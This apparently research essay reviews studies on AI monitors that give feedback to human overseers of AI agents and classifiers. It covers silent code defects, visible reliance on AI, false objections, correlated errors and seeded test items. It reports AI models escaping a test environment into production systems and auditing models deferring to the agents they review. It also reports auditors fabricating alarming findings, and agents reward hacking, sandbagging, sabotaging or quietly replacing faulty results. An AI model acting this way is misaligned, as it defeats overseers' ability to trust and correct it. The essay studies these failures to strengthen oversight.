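When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice, the quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made raters less accurate than those who worked alone. Unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may not explain the whole rise, because weaker raters may have dropped out between the waves. But anyone who had introduced a monitor between the waves, without a control group, would have credited it with a gain of nearly 8 points.

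### Defects that pass the visible tests

The raters in these studies judged short, separate questions. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the work of supervising a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills worked on six small programming tasks, in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over.

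In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed the supplied tests on another, and had a silent defect on the third, where it passed the tests but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. In one such task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

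Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but many of these checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, could not have exposed the defect. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but failed to see what it meant.

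People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated, whereas better programmers caught more defects. An organisation might therefore gain more from feedback that teaches reviewers about code than about agents, though the evidence is weak because there were only 36 participants.

Doctors have a similar difficulty. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only six of them mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. Half had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which did not help. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer held steady, but their confidence in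 those first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Without feedback on who was right, they seem to have taken the growing disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse. Committing first may still preserve skill, as the umpires' experience with the earpiece suggests, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to help people catch more errors.

### What programmers did after seeing their results

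Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

Participants went beyond the required tests about 92% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31% in the first. More of their checks also targeted the task's requirements, though that increase could have been due to chance. If the results did cause the improvement, it looks more like a gain in skill than in effort, which is the kind of gain an AI monitor should produce.

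The improvement has at least two other possible explanations. Everyone saw their results, so it may have come from practice with the tasks and the interface. The second round also repeated the first round's order of correct code, silent defect and visible failure, so a participant who learned that their second solution had failed could have guessed that the second task in the next round needed closer checking. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". A reviewer who suspects a trap will catch more defects, but the detection figures don't show whether participants also grew more suspicious of correct code.

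The results did not measurably change participants' confidence. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks was 4.17 before the results and 4.09 after. In the second round, participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 3.94 on average, close to the 4.22 of those who resolved it. People may need more than one report on three solutions to learn how often they are wrong. Until then, asking reviewers how sure they are may give a monitor little useful information.

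Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do. A monitor could ask this question after each approval and recommend a second look when the rating is lower than usual for that reviewer.

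Timing may also have mattered in the study. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had worked on one correct piece of code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be misleading. But if a single good output is enough to relax a reviewer, a weekly report will do little to keep reviewers alert, and a monitor would have to rely on what they remember about the defects themselves.

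### Outcome feedback in studies of people and AI

The wider research on people who work with AI has mostly ignored feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 studies included conditions in which participants were told the correct answers, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't.

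Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is positive when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Synergy averaged −0.17 standard deviations in the studies without feedback and 0.12 in those with it. Neither figure clearly differed from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with synergy averaging −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the second figure comes from only 24 results.

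Berger and colleagues think people can use an AI's explanations well only if they can find out when those explanations lead to wrong answers. This fits Jain and colleagues' findings, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts had no easy way to tell good reasoning from bad. But the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many ways. Berger and colleagues checked the features recorded in the original meta-analysis and found that none changed the pattern, which helps but can't replace a randomised comparison.

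It is also unclear what participants learned from the feedback. Synergy can rise because people catch more of the AI's errors, or because they stop overruling it when it is right. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That improves overall accuracy, but an overseer who learns only to do this will catch fewer of the AI's errors.

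Feedback on ordinary cases pushes reviewers toward deferring to the AI. Suppose a reviewer overrules a good classifier 100 times in a month and is right 20 times. A monitor that reports every outcome will tell the reviewer 80 times that they should have agreed. The obvious conclusion is to overrule the classifier less, but a reviewer who stopped altogether would avoid 80 mistakes and miss all 20 of the classifier's errors. To teach the reviewer when to overrule, the monitor would have to point out what those 20 cases had in common.

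Two recent experiments come close to testing outcome feedback directly. In the first, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with AI assistants that differed in how often they were right. With feedback after each conversation, participants came to rely more on the more accurate assistants. The second experiment repeated the procedure without feedback, with 144 psychology students, and their reliance didn't change as the conversations went on, even though their stated opinions of the assistants partly reflected the difference in accuracy. Because these were separate experiments, the participants may also have differed, but the comparison is still some of the clearest evidence that people need feedback, as well as experience with an AI, to learn how much to rely on it.

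*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer still to AI monitoring. Participants judged how likely it was that a cell in a picture was a blast, an immature blood cell. In one phase, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the true answer. The AI was right about 94% of the time. Participants' probabilities became better calibrated when the AI's were miscalibrated, so the most accurate monitor may not always improve people's judgment the most.

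Classrooms are starting to use this kind of feedback for training. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a platform that inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-generated code and gives students feedback as they find and repair them. The bugs are seeded items used for practice instead of testing. The study covers how students respond to the bugs, how they repair them and how much they think they learn. Only a later test on new code would show whether they become better reviewers.

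### Telling people how well the AI performs

Information about the AI is easier to produce than feedback about the overseer, because an organisation can measure the AI's accuracy once and show it to everyone. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of this information with 272 people, who predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time.

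| What participants saw | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without an AI. Unlike a general statement about accuracy, a figure for the specific case helps people decide which predictions to doubt.

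That figure can also mislead. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, was deceptively high in half of its mistakes. Participants who saw these figures were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when the figure was low, and more likely to follow them when it was high. Mistakes made with high confidence are the dangerous ones for an overseer, because an agent's low confidence gives some warning.

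Every participant also learned after each decision whether it had been correct, so the experiment can't show what effect feedback had. Feedback on 50 decisions in a row, including practice, wasn't enough to make the prediction alone clearly useful. Income is only loosely related to the facts in a profile, and the laboratory experiments on cues found that people learn slowly from single outcomes in tasks like that.

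### Whether compliance is the right target

An organisation might measure something easier to observe, such as whether overseers follow the rules. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Compliance* studied whether employees follow their employer's policies on the use of AI, which is different from accepting the AI's recommendations. The researchers followed 303 employees through surveys, personnel records and system logs, and then ran a randomised experiment. Positive feedback on performance increased compliance and negative feedback reduced it. Both effects were stronger among employees who saw AI as a larger part of their identity.

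These results seem to conflict with Kluger and DeNisi's finding that good and bad news had similar effects on average, and with the experiments in which criticism worked better than praise on tasks that require vigilance. But the studies measured different outcomes. Someone who has just received bad news may resent the employer and ignore its policies, yet still check the next script more carefully.

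Compliance helps if the policy requires something useful, such as opening every script before approving it. But nearly all the programmers who missed silent defects had done more checking than the rules required, so their activity logs would have looked excellent. If the policy simply told reviewers to use the classifier, they could comply perfectly while catching a smaller share of errors. A monitor that praised reviewers for following procedure might therefore increase compliance without helping them catch more errors.

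### When an evaluator can see how often people follow the AI

Many systems already record how often a person changes their answer to match the AI's. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when workers know that an evaluator will see this figure. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They chose a category, saw the AI's suggestion, and could switch to it if it differed from their own. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker was more accurate alone.

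A human-resources specialist would rate the workers, and 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same task again.

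| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answer, but that answer was no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing when to switch. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private. This cut the accuracy those workers gained from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the visible group's gain of 20.3. The visible group therefore lost about as much accuracy as it would have by skipping switches at random.

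The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. At the end, they could choose whether their public feedback would highlight their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would refer only to the task, 12% chose confidence. When they believed it would also show whether they had used AI more than average, 26% did. Overseers could feel this pressure more strongly, because their employer hired them for their judgment.

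Some workers learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others. Their fear of being judged for using AI may have been realistic. When returning workers rated one another's records, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they marked people down for using AI. Three switches to the AI's answer lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

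In Almog's model of the decision, scoring workers on their reliance on AI is risky even when accuracy also counts, because any reward or penalty for following the AI lowers accuracy. Suppose a worker is 70% sure of their first answer, and the AI's suggestion has an 80% chance of being right. To be as accurate as possible, they should switch whenever they are less than 80% sure. If they expect each switch to hurt their rating as much as a 15-point drop in accuracy on that image, they will switch only when they are less than 65% sure. They will therefore keep their first answer, which lowers their expected accuracy on that image by 10 points. If each switch instead earned them credit worth 15 points, they would abandon even answers they were 90% sure of.

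This conclusion assumes that people would otherwise switch at the right point. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study appear to have followed the AI too readily, and a penalty could push people like that in the right direction. An organisation worried about rubber-stamping might therefore even want to make reliance visible. But Almog's results suggest that this would increase disagreement of every kind, including rejections of correct verdicts, so people would shift their criterion for disagreeing without getting better at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

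### Scoring agreement and overrides

Feedback from an AI monitor could easily recreate this experiment by accident. A reviewer whose dashboard reads "You agreed with the classifier 98% of the time" may start to disagree a little more often, and one who sees "You overrode the classifier 14 times, and your team averaged 5" may start to defer to it more. Reviewers can make either change without opening any of the scripts.

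The number of overrides also doesn't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose the monitor seeds 40 cases into the work of each of two reviewers, and the classifier is wrong on 20 of them. The first reviewer corrects 12 of the classifier's errors and overturns 2 of its correct verdicts. The second corrects 7 and overturns 7. Both have overridden the classifier 14 times, but the first clearly has some ability to tell when it is wrong, while the second did no better than someone picking cases at random.

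A monitor should report the two figures separately and explain the evidence in the cases the reviewer got wrong. A reviewer who simply agrees more often, or less often, improves one figure but worsens the other, so reporting both doesn't reward agreement or disagreement for its own sake.

Almog's workers changed their behaviour even though the specialist had instructions to consider only accuracy. Promising reviewers that overrides don't count may therefore not be enough if their manager can still see how often they override. An organisation that needs override rates to check on the classifier could pool them across the team, so that managers never see an individual's rate. Almog tested only reliance that an evaluator could see, so the experiment doesn't show whether privately telling reviewers about their own overrides would distort their judgment in the same way.

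## What a mistaken monitor teaches the overseer

To report a reviewer's justified and unjustified overrides separately, a monitor needs the correct answers. It has them for seeded items, but for ordinary cases it has to infer them, so it will sometimes mark reviewers' correct decisions as wrong. Most research on feedback leaves this problem out because the experimenters knew the answers.

### How many objections are false

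Suppose every action is either safe or dangerous. The overseer judges a share h of actions correctly, and the monitor judges a share m correctly. Their mistakes are independent, so the monitor is as likely to err when the overseer is right as when the overseer is wrong. The monitor objects whenever it disagrees with the overseer, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement because there are only two possible answers.

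- The overseer is right and the monitor wrong with probability (1 − m)h, which produces a false objection.
- The overseer is wrong and the monitor right with probability m(1 − h), which produces a correct one.

The share of "you were wrong" messages that are false is therefore:

(1 − m)h ÷ [(1 − m)h + m(1 − h)]

The table applies this to a monitor that is right 90% of the time.

| Overseer's accuracy | Correct objections per 1,000 actions | False objections per 1,000 actions | Share of objections that are false |
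| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

If a monitor's accuracy stays the same while the overseer improves, a larger share of its objections will be false. The number of false objections hardly changes, but the overseer makes fewer mistakes for the monitor to find. An overseer who learned to trust the monitor as a beginner would later give up good judgments because of it. For only 10% of its objections to be false when the overseer is right 95% of the time, the monitor would have to be correct about 99.4% of the time.

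Over the same range, the share of "you were right" messages that are false falls from 2.7% to 0.6%, provided the mistakes are independent.

### When the monitor and the overseen AI make the same mistakes

A monitor's mistaken objections are probably not rare. In the rater study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted human committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and the committees were wrong on 15.5%. If Sonnet had been the monitor, 12.7 ÷ (12.7 + 15.5), or 45%, of its objections on those questions would have been to correct judgments. For Gemini the figure is 48%. These percentages are illustrative, since neither model gave anyone feedback in the study. A single overseer would probably be less accurate than a committee, which would lower the share of mistaken objections.

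If Sonnet's errors had been independent of the committees', its result would have been almost the same, 47%. The overlap in their errors matters more when Sonnet's agreement reassures a committee. Both were wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Whenever they had chosen the same wrong answer, Sonnet would have confirmed it.

Errors overlapped even more between the two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini (a correlation of 0.60), than between humans and a model (0.41). A monitor from a different company than the agent may therefore be less independent than it seems. Humans were right and the model wrong relatively often on the questions about deceptive AI, where an organisation would least want a monitor's feedback to make its reviewers drop their suspicions.

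Overlap is most harmful when the reviewer is supposed to catch another AI's errors. In the earlier example, a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 actions, and the reviewer corrects 100 of its 200 errors but wrongly overrules it on 240 other actions. The table below adds a monitor that is right on 900 of the 1,000. In the first column, its 100 errors are independent of the classifier's. In the second, 80 of them fall on actions the classifier also got wrong.

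| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justified overrides that the monitor marks wrong (of 100) | 10 | 40 |
| Missed classifier errors that the monitor marks right (of 100) | 10 | 40 |
| Unjustified overrides that the monitor marks wrong (of 240) | 216 | 234 |
| Share of all objections that are false | 18% | 16% |

The second monitor looks at least as good as the first by the usual measures, since it is equally accurate and slightly fewer of its objections are false. But it marks as mistakes four times as many of the justified overrides, which are the reason to have a reviewer. Suppose the classifier and the monitor both judge scripts partly by their names, and a script called "routine clean-up" deletes active customers. The monitor may tell a reviewer who reads line 14 and blocks the script that it was fine, and tell a colleague who approved it unread that they were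 right. After enough of these messages, both reviewers will approve the next such script. Accurate feedback on ordinary cases already pushes reviewers towards deference, and here the monitor mislabels the cases that could teach them when to dissent. A monitor that was a copy of the classifier would mark all 100 justified overrides as mistakes.

In July 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt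 the perspective of the agent" it was reviewing.

Adding a second AI didn't necessarily help. Semafor describes an analysis agent that failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. A model from another company might also be swayed by thousands of pages of an agent's own reasoning, so it isn't clear that these errors happened because the models were related.

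A monitor can also copy errors from a verdict it has read. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that had to decide whether any agent in a chain had caused a defect. Its instructions said that there might be no defect, in which case it should report none. When nothing was wrong but another agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor still named a culprit 62.6% of the time. It named one in only 40.4% of the episodes that did contain a defect, and it almost never made an accusation that no other agent had made first. A monitor that sees the classifier's verdict before judging the reviewer might repeat that verdict as if it were an independent judgment, so its designers should hide the verdict from it.

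### False alarms from AI auditors

OpenTools' November 2026 news item *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* carried the heading "3,000 False Alarms for Every 2,000 Real Catches". It appears to describe an October pilot in which Hall and Thompson asked five AI models to find misbehaviour in agent transcripts that METR (2025) had collected and partly labelled by hand. With the threshold set so that the models flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Catching more meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where someone has to catch nearly every case.

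Even a decent auditor can raise three false alarms for every two catches. One that catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of good ones will do so if 4% of transcripts are bad. The ratio can be worse in oversight, because a competent reviewer has already removed most of the bad cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer blocks 7 of them and approves everything else. A monitor with the same error rates would object to about 50 of the harmless approvals and 2 of the dangerous ones, so about 95% of its objections would be false.

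The 5% may be inaccurate. METR expected about 6% of the labels on its presumed harmless runs to be wrong, so some of the "false alarms" could be real misbehaviour that human labellers missed. Most of the sandbagging was also artificial. Researchers typically produced it by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning, so the 80% may not hold for an agent that sandbags without being told to.

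Training can make false alarms more common. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded AI auditors for how concerning their findings looked, or for identifying a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang got good audits with few false positives only after they based the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations and included models with nothing to find in the training. A company that rewarded its monitor for the number of reviewer errors it found would be repeating their first approach.

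### What people learn from false feedback

Psychologists have given people false feedback on purpose, mostly in visual search experiments. People miss more targets when targets are rare, largely because they come to need more evidence before reporting one. Researchers have tried to counter this by telling people they missed more targets than they had.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, of which 20 contained one. After each of the first four blocks, one group read two invented figures, that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. Compared with people who received no feedback, this group missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer (a shift in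 criterion), but not measurably better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without (sensitivity). They also took longer to decide that an image was clear, though they rated their own effort lower than the other groups rated theirs. Falsely telling people that their miss rate was slightly better than average made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, participants read false feedback that they were both missing too many cancers and raising three times as many false alarms as other people. They raised more false alarms than the group without feedback and didn't reliably miss fewer cancers.

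These participants read false summaries, but an earlier experiment by Schwark and colleagues, which Kunar and colleagues describe, tested something closer to a monitor that gets single cases wrong. People searched for a letter, and on 20% of the trials without a target, the feedback falsely implied that they had missed one. They too missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms, although a points scheme for right and wrong answers may have contributed.

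If overseers respond in the same way, a monitor that wrongly objects to their approvals will lead them to block more. A monitor that shares the agent's blind spots will mostly err by endorsing bad approvals, which will lead them to block less. Neither should make them better at reading scripts. However, all of these experiments were short, and participants couldn't check the feedback. A reviewer who can open the script may catch the monitor in a mistake and start ignoring it, including its correct objections. I know of no better evidence about overseers who receive a mix of true and false objections over months.

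Accurate feedback can also bias people's judgment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which accurate feedback on every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets. In one set, both novices and experts looking for abnormal blood cells showed this effect, while people without feedback showed no reliable shift. The likely reason is that nearly all the feedback confirms there was nothing to find. An accurate monitor that comments on every approval could therefore make reviewers more lenient, and a few false objections might partly offset this.

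That is a weak reason to exaggerate. In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues had some people read a passage stressing the medical importance of finding cancers before they began the search, while others read a neutral passage. The first group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. An organisation could remind reviewers of the harm a deleted database can do without lying to them about their record.

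### Seeded items and airport screening

The surest way to avoid false objections is to give feedback only where the answer is known. Airports have done this for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

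Threat detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is or which settings produce it.

Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One real trial in ten contained a T. Adding 50 seeded trials with feedback to 250 real ones raised detection on the real trials without raising false alarms. In a later experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the seeded targets were of one kind, students got better at finding only that kind. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often in the seeded trials, which may explain the result.

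The feedback mattered less than the seeding. Detection improved even in a group that received no feedback on seeded trials, and the gain did not differ reliably from that of a group with feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making targets seem more common. If so, the benefit could fade soon after the seeding stops. Feedback may still have helped with the target that appeared in only a fifth of the seeded trials, since only the group with feedback improved on it.

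Seeding deletion scripts may therefore not help an overseer detect scripts that leak data, and could even draw attention away from them. Letters are also easy to tell apart, and false alarms were so rare that Becker and colleagues could not calculate d' or the criterion. With ambiguous scripts, making dangerous ones seem more common might lead reviewers to block more harmless ones, which is another reason to seed harmless items as well.

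Critics can fairly object that seeded items differ from real failures. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that visual artifacts or implausible scenarios sometimes make projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Screeners might learn to spot the artifacts, and overseers might likewise recognize a planted script by an odd file name or a customer table that nobody uses.

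Seeded failures don't have to match real ones exactly. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Becker and colleagues followed up, seeded guns and knives improved the detection of different guns and knives. Reusing real failures, as Yin and colleagues suggest, would help further, but an organisation can't reuse the failures that the agent, the monitor and the reviewers all miss, which are the ones reviewers most need to practise on.

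The organisation can also use seeded items to test the monitor, and much of this objection does not apply to that use. It can count how often the monitor errs on the cases that the agent or classifier got wrong. This count would distinguish the two monitors in the table above, which overall accuracy would not. It would also show when a reviewer has become good enough that most of the monitor's objections are false.

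### Adjudication, uncertainty and a right of reply

An organisation that wants feedback on ordinary cases could have a person settle disputes between the monitor and the reviewer before the reviewer hears about them. If the monitor is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 95%, they disagree on 140 of every 1,000 decisions. If the adjudicator is also right 90% of the time, and errs independently of both, about 40 correct objections and 10 false ones reach the reviewer. The share of objections that are false drops from 68% to 19%. This takes 140 extra reviews to produce 40 useful lessons, and the adjudicator never sees the decisions on which the monitor and the reviewer made the same mistake. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of undisputed decisions would expose some of these mistakes.

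Adjudicators may also lean towards the AI. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked answers from a model they knew was usually right. After researching online, they were more confident than before in its answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. An adjudicator could likewise read the case for each side without knowing which came from the monitor.

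Overseers can save time by using a monitor's alarms to choose what to read, even when the monitor's own conclusions fall short. Anthropic tested its audit on three models that would commit sabotage, and its automated auditor alone identified only one. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) applies a similar idea to false alarms by ranking them for human review. Each alarm stays in force until someone has looked at it, so a bad ranking wastes time but doesn't cancel a real warning.

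The monitor could also state its confidence, or withhold objections when its confidence is low. Both options depend on how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%, where chance would give 50%. Withholding low-confidence objections would remove some correct objections along with some false ones, and it would keep the monitor's confident errors. The monitor's track record with similar reviewers may be more useful to a reviewer than a confidence score for a single case. Telling a good reviewer that "about two in three objections to reviewers with your record turn out to be mistaken" would at least stop them from treating each objection as a verdict.

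A right of reply lets the reviewer contest an objection and have the answer recorded. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer override any automatic label on an agent's behaviour. The tool keeps the original label and can restore it, which makes it possible to study where the reviewer and the tool disagree. The tool's automatic detectors needed this check because their rules could not represent some behaviours, such as an agent quietly replacing a faulty result.

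Replying to the monitor's feedback takes time, and a reviewer can only do it well if the monitor has shown its evidence. Some reviewers will contest everything that hurts their score, and others will accept false objections to avoid an argument. If the organisation then retrained the monitor on uncontested labels, it would treat those false objections as correct. Reviewers also have little reason to contest praise, so mistaken praise would go unchallenged unless someone checked it separately.
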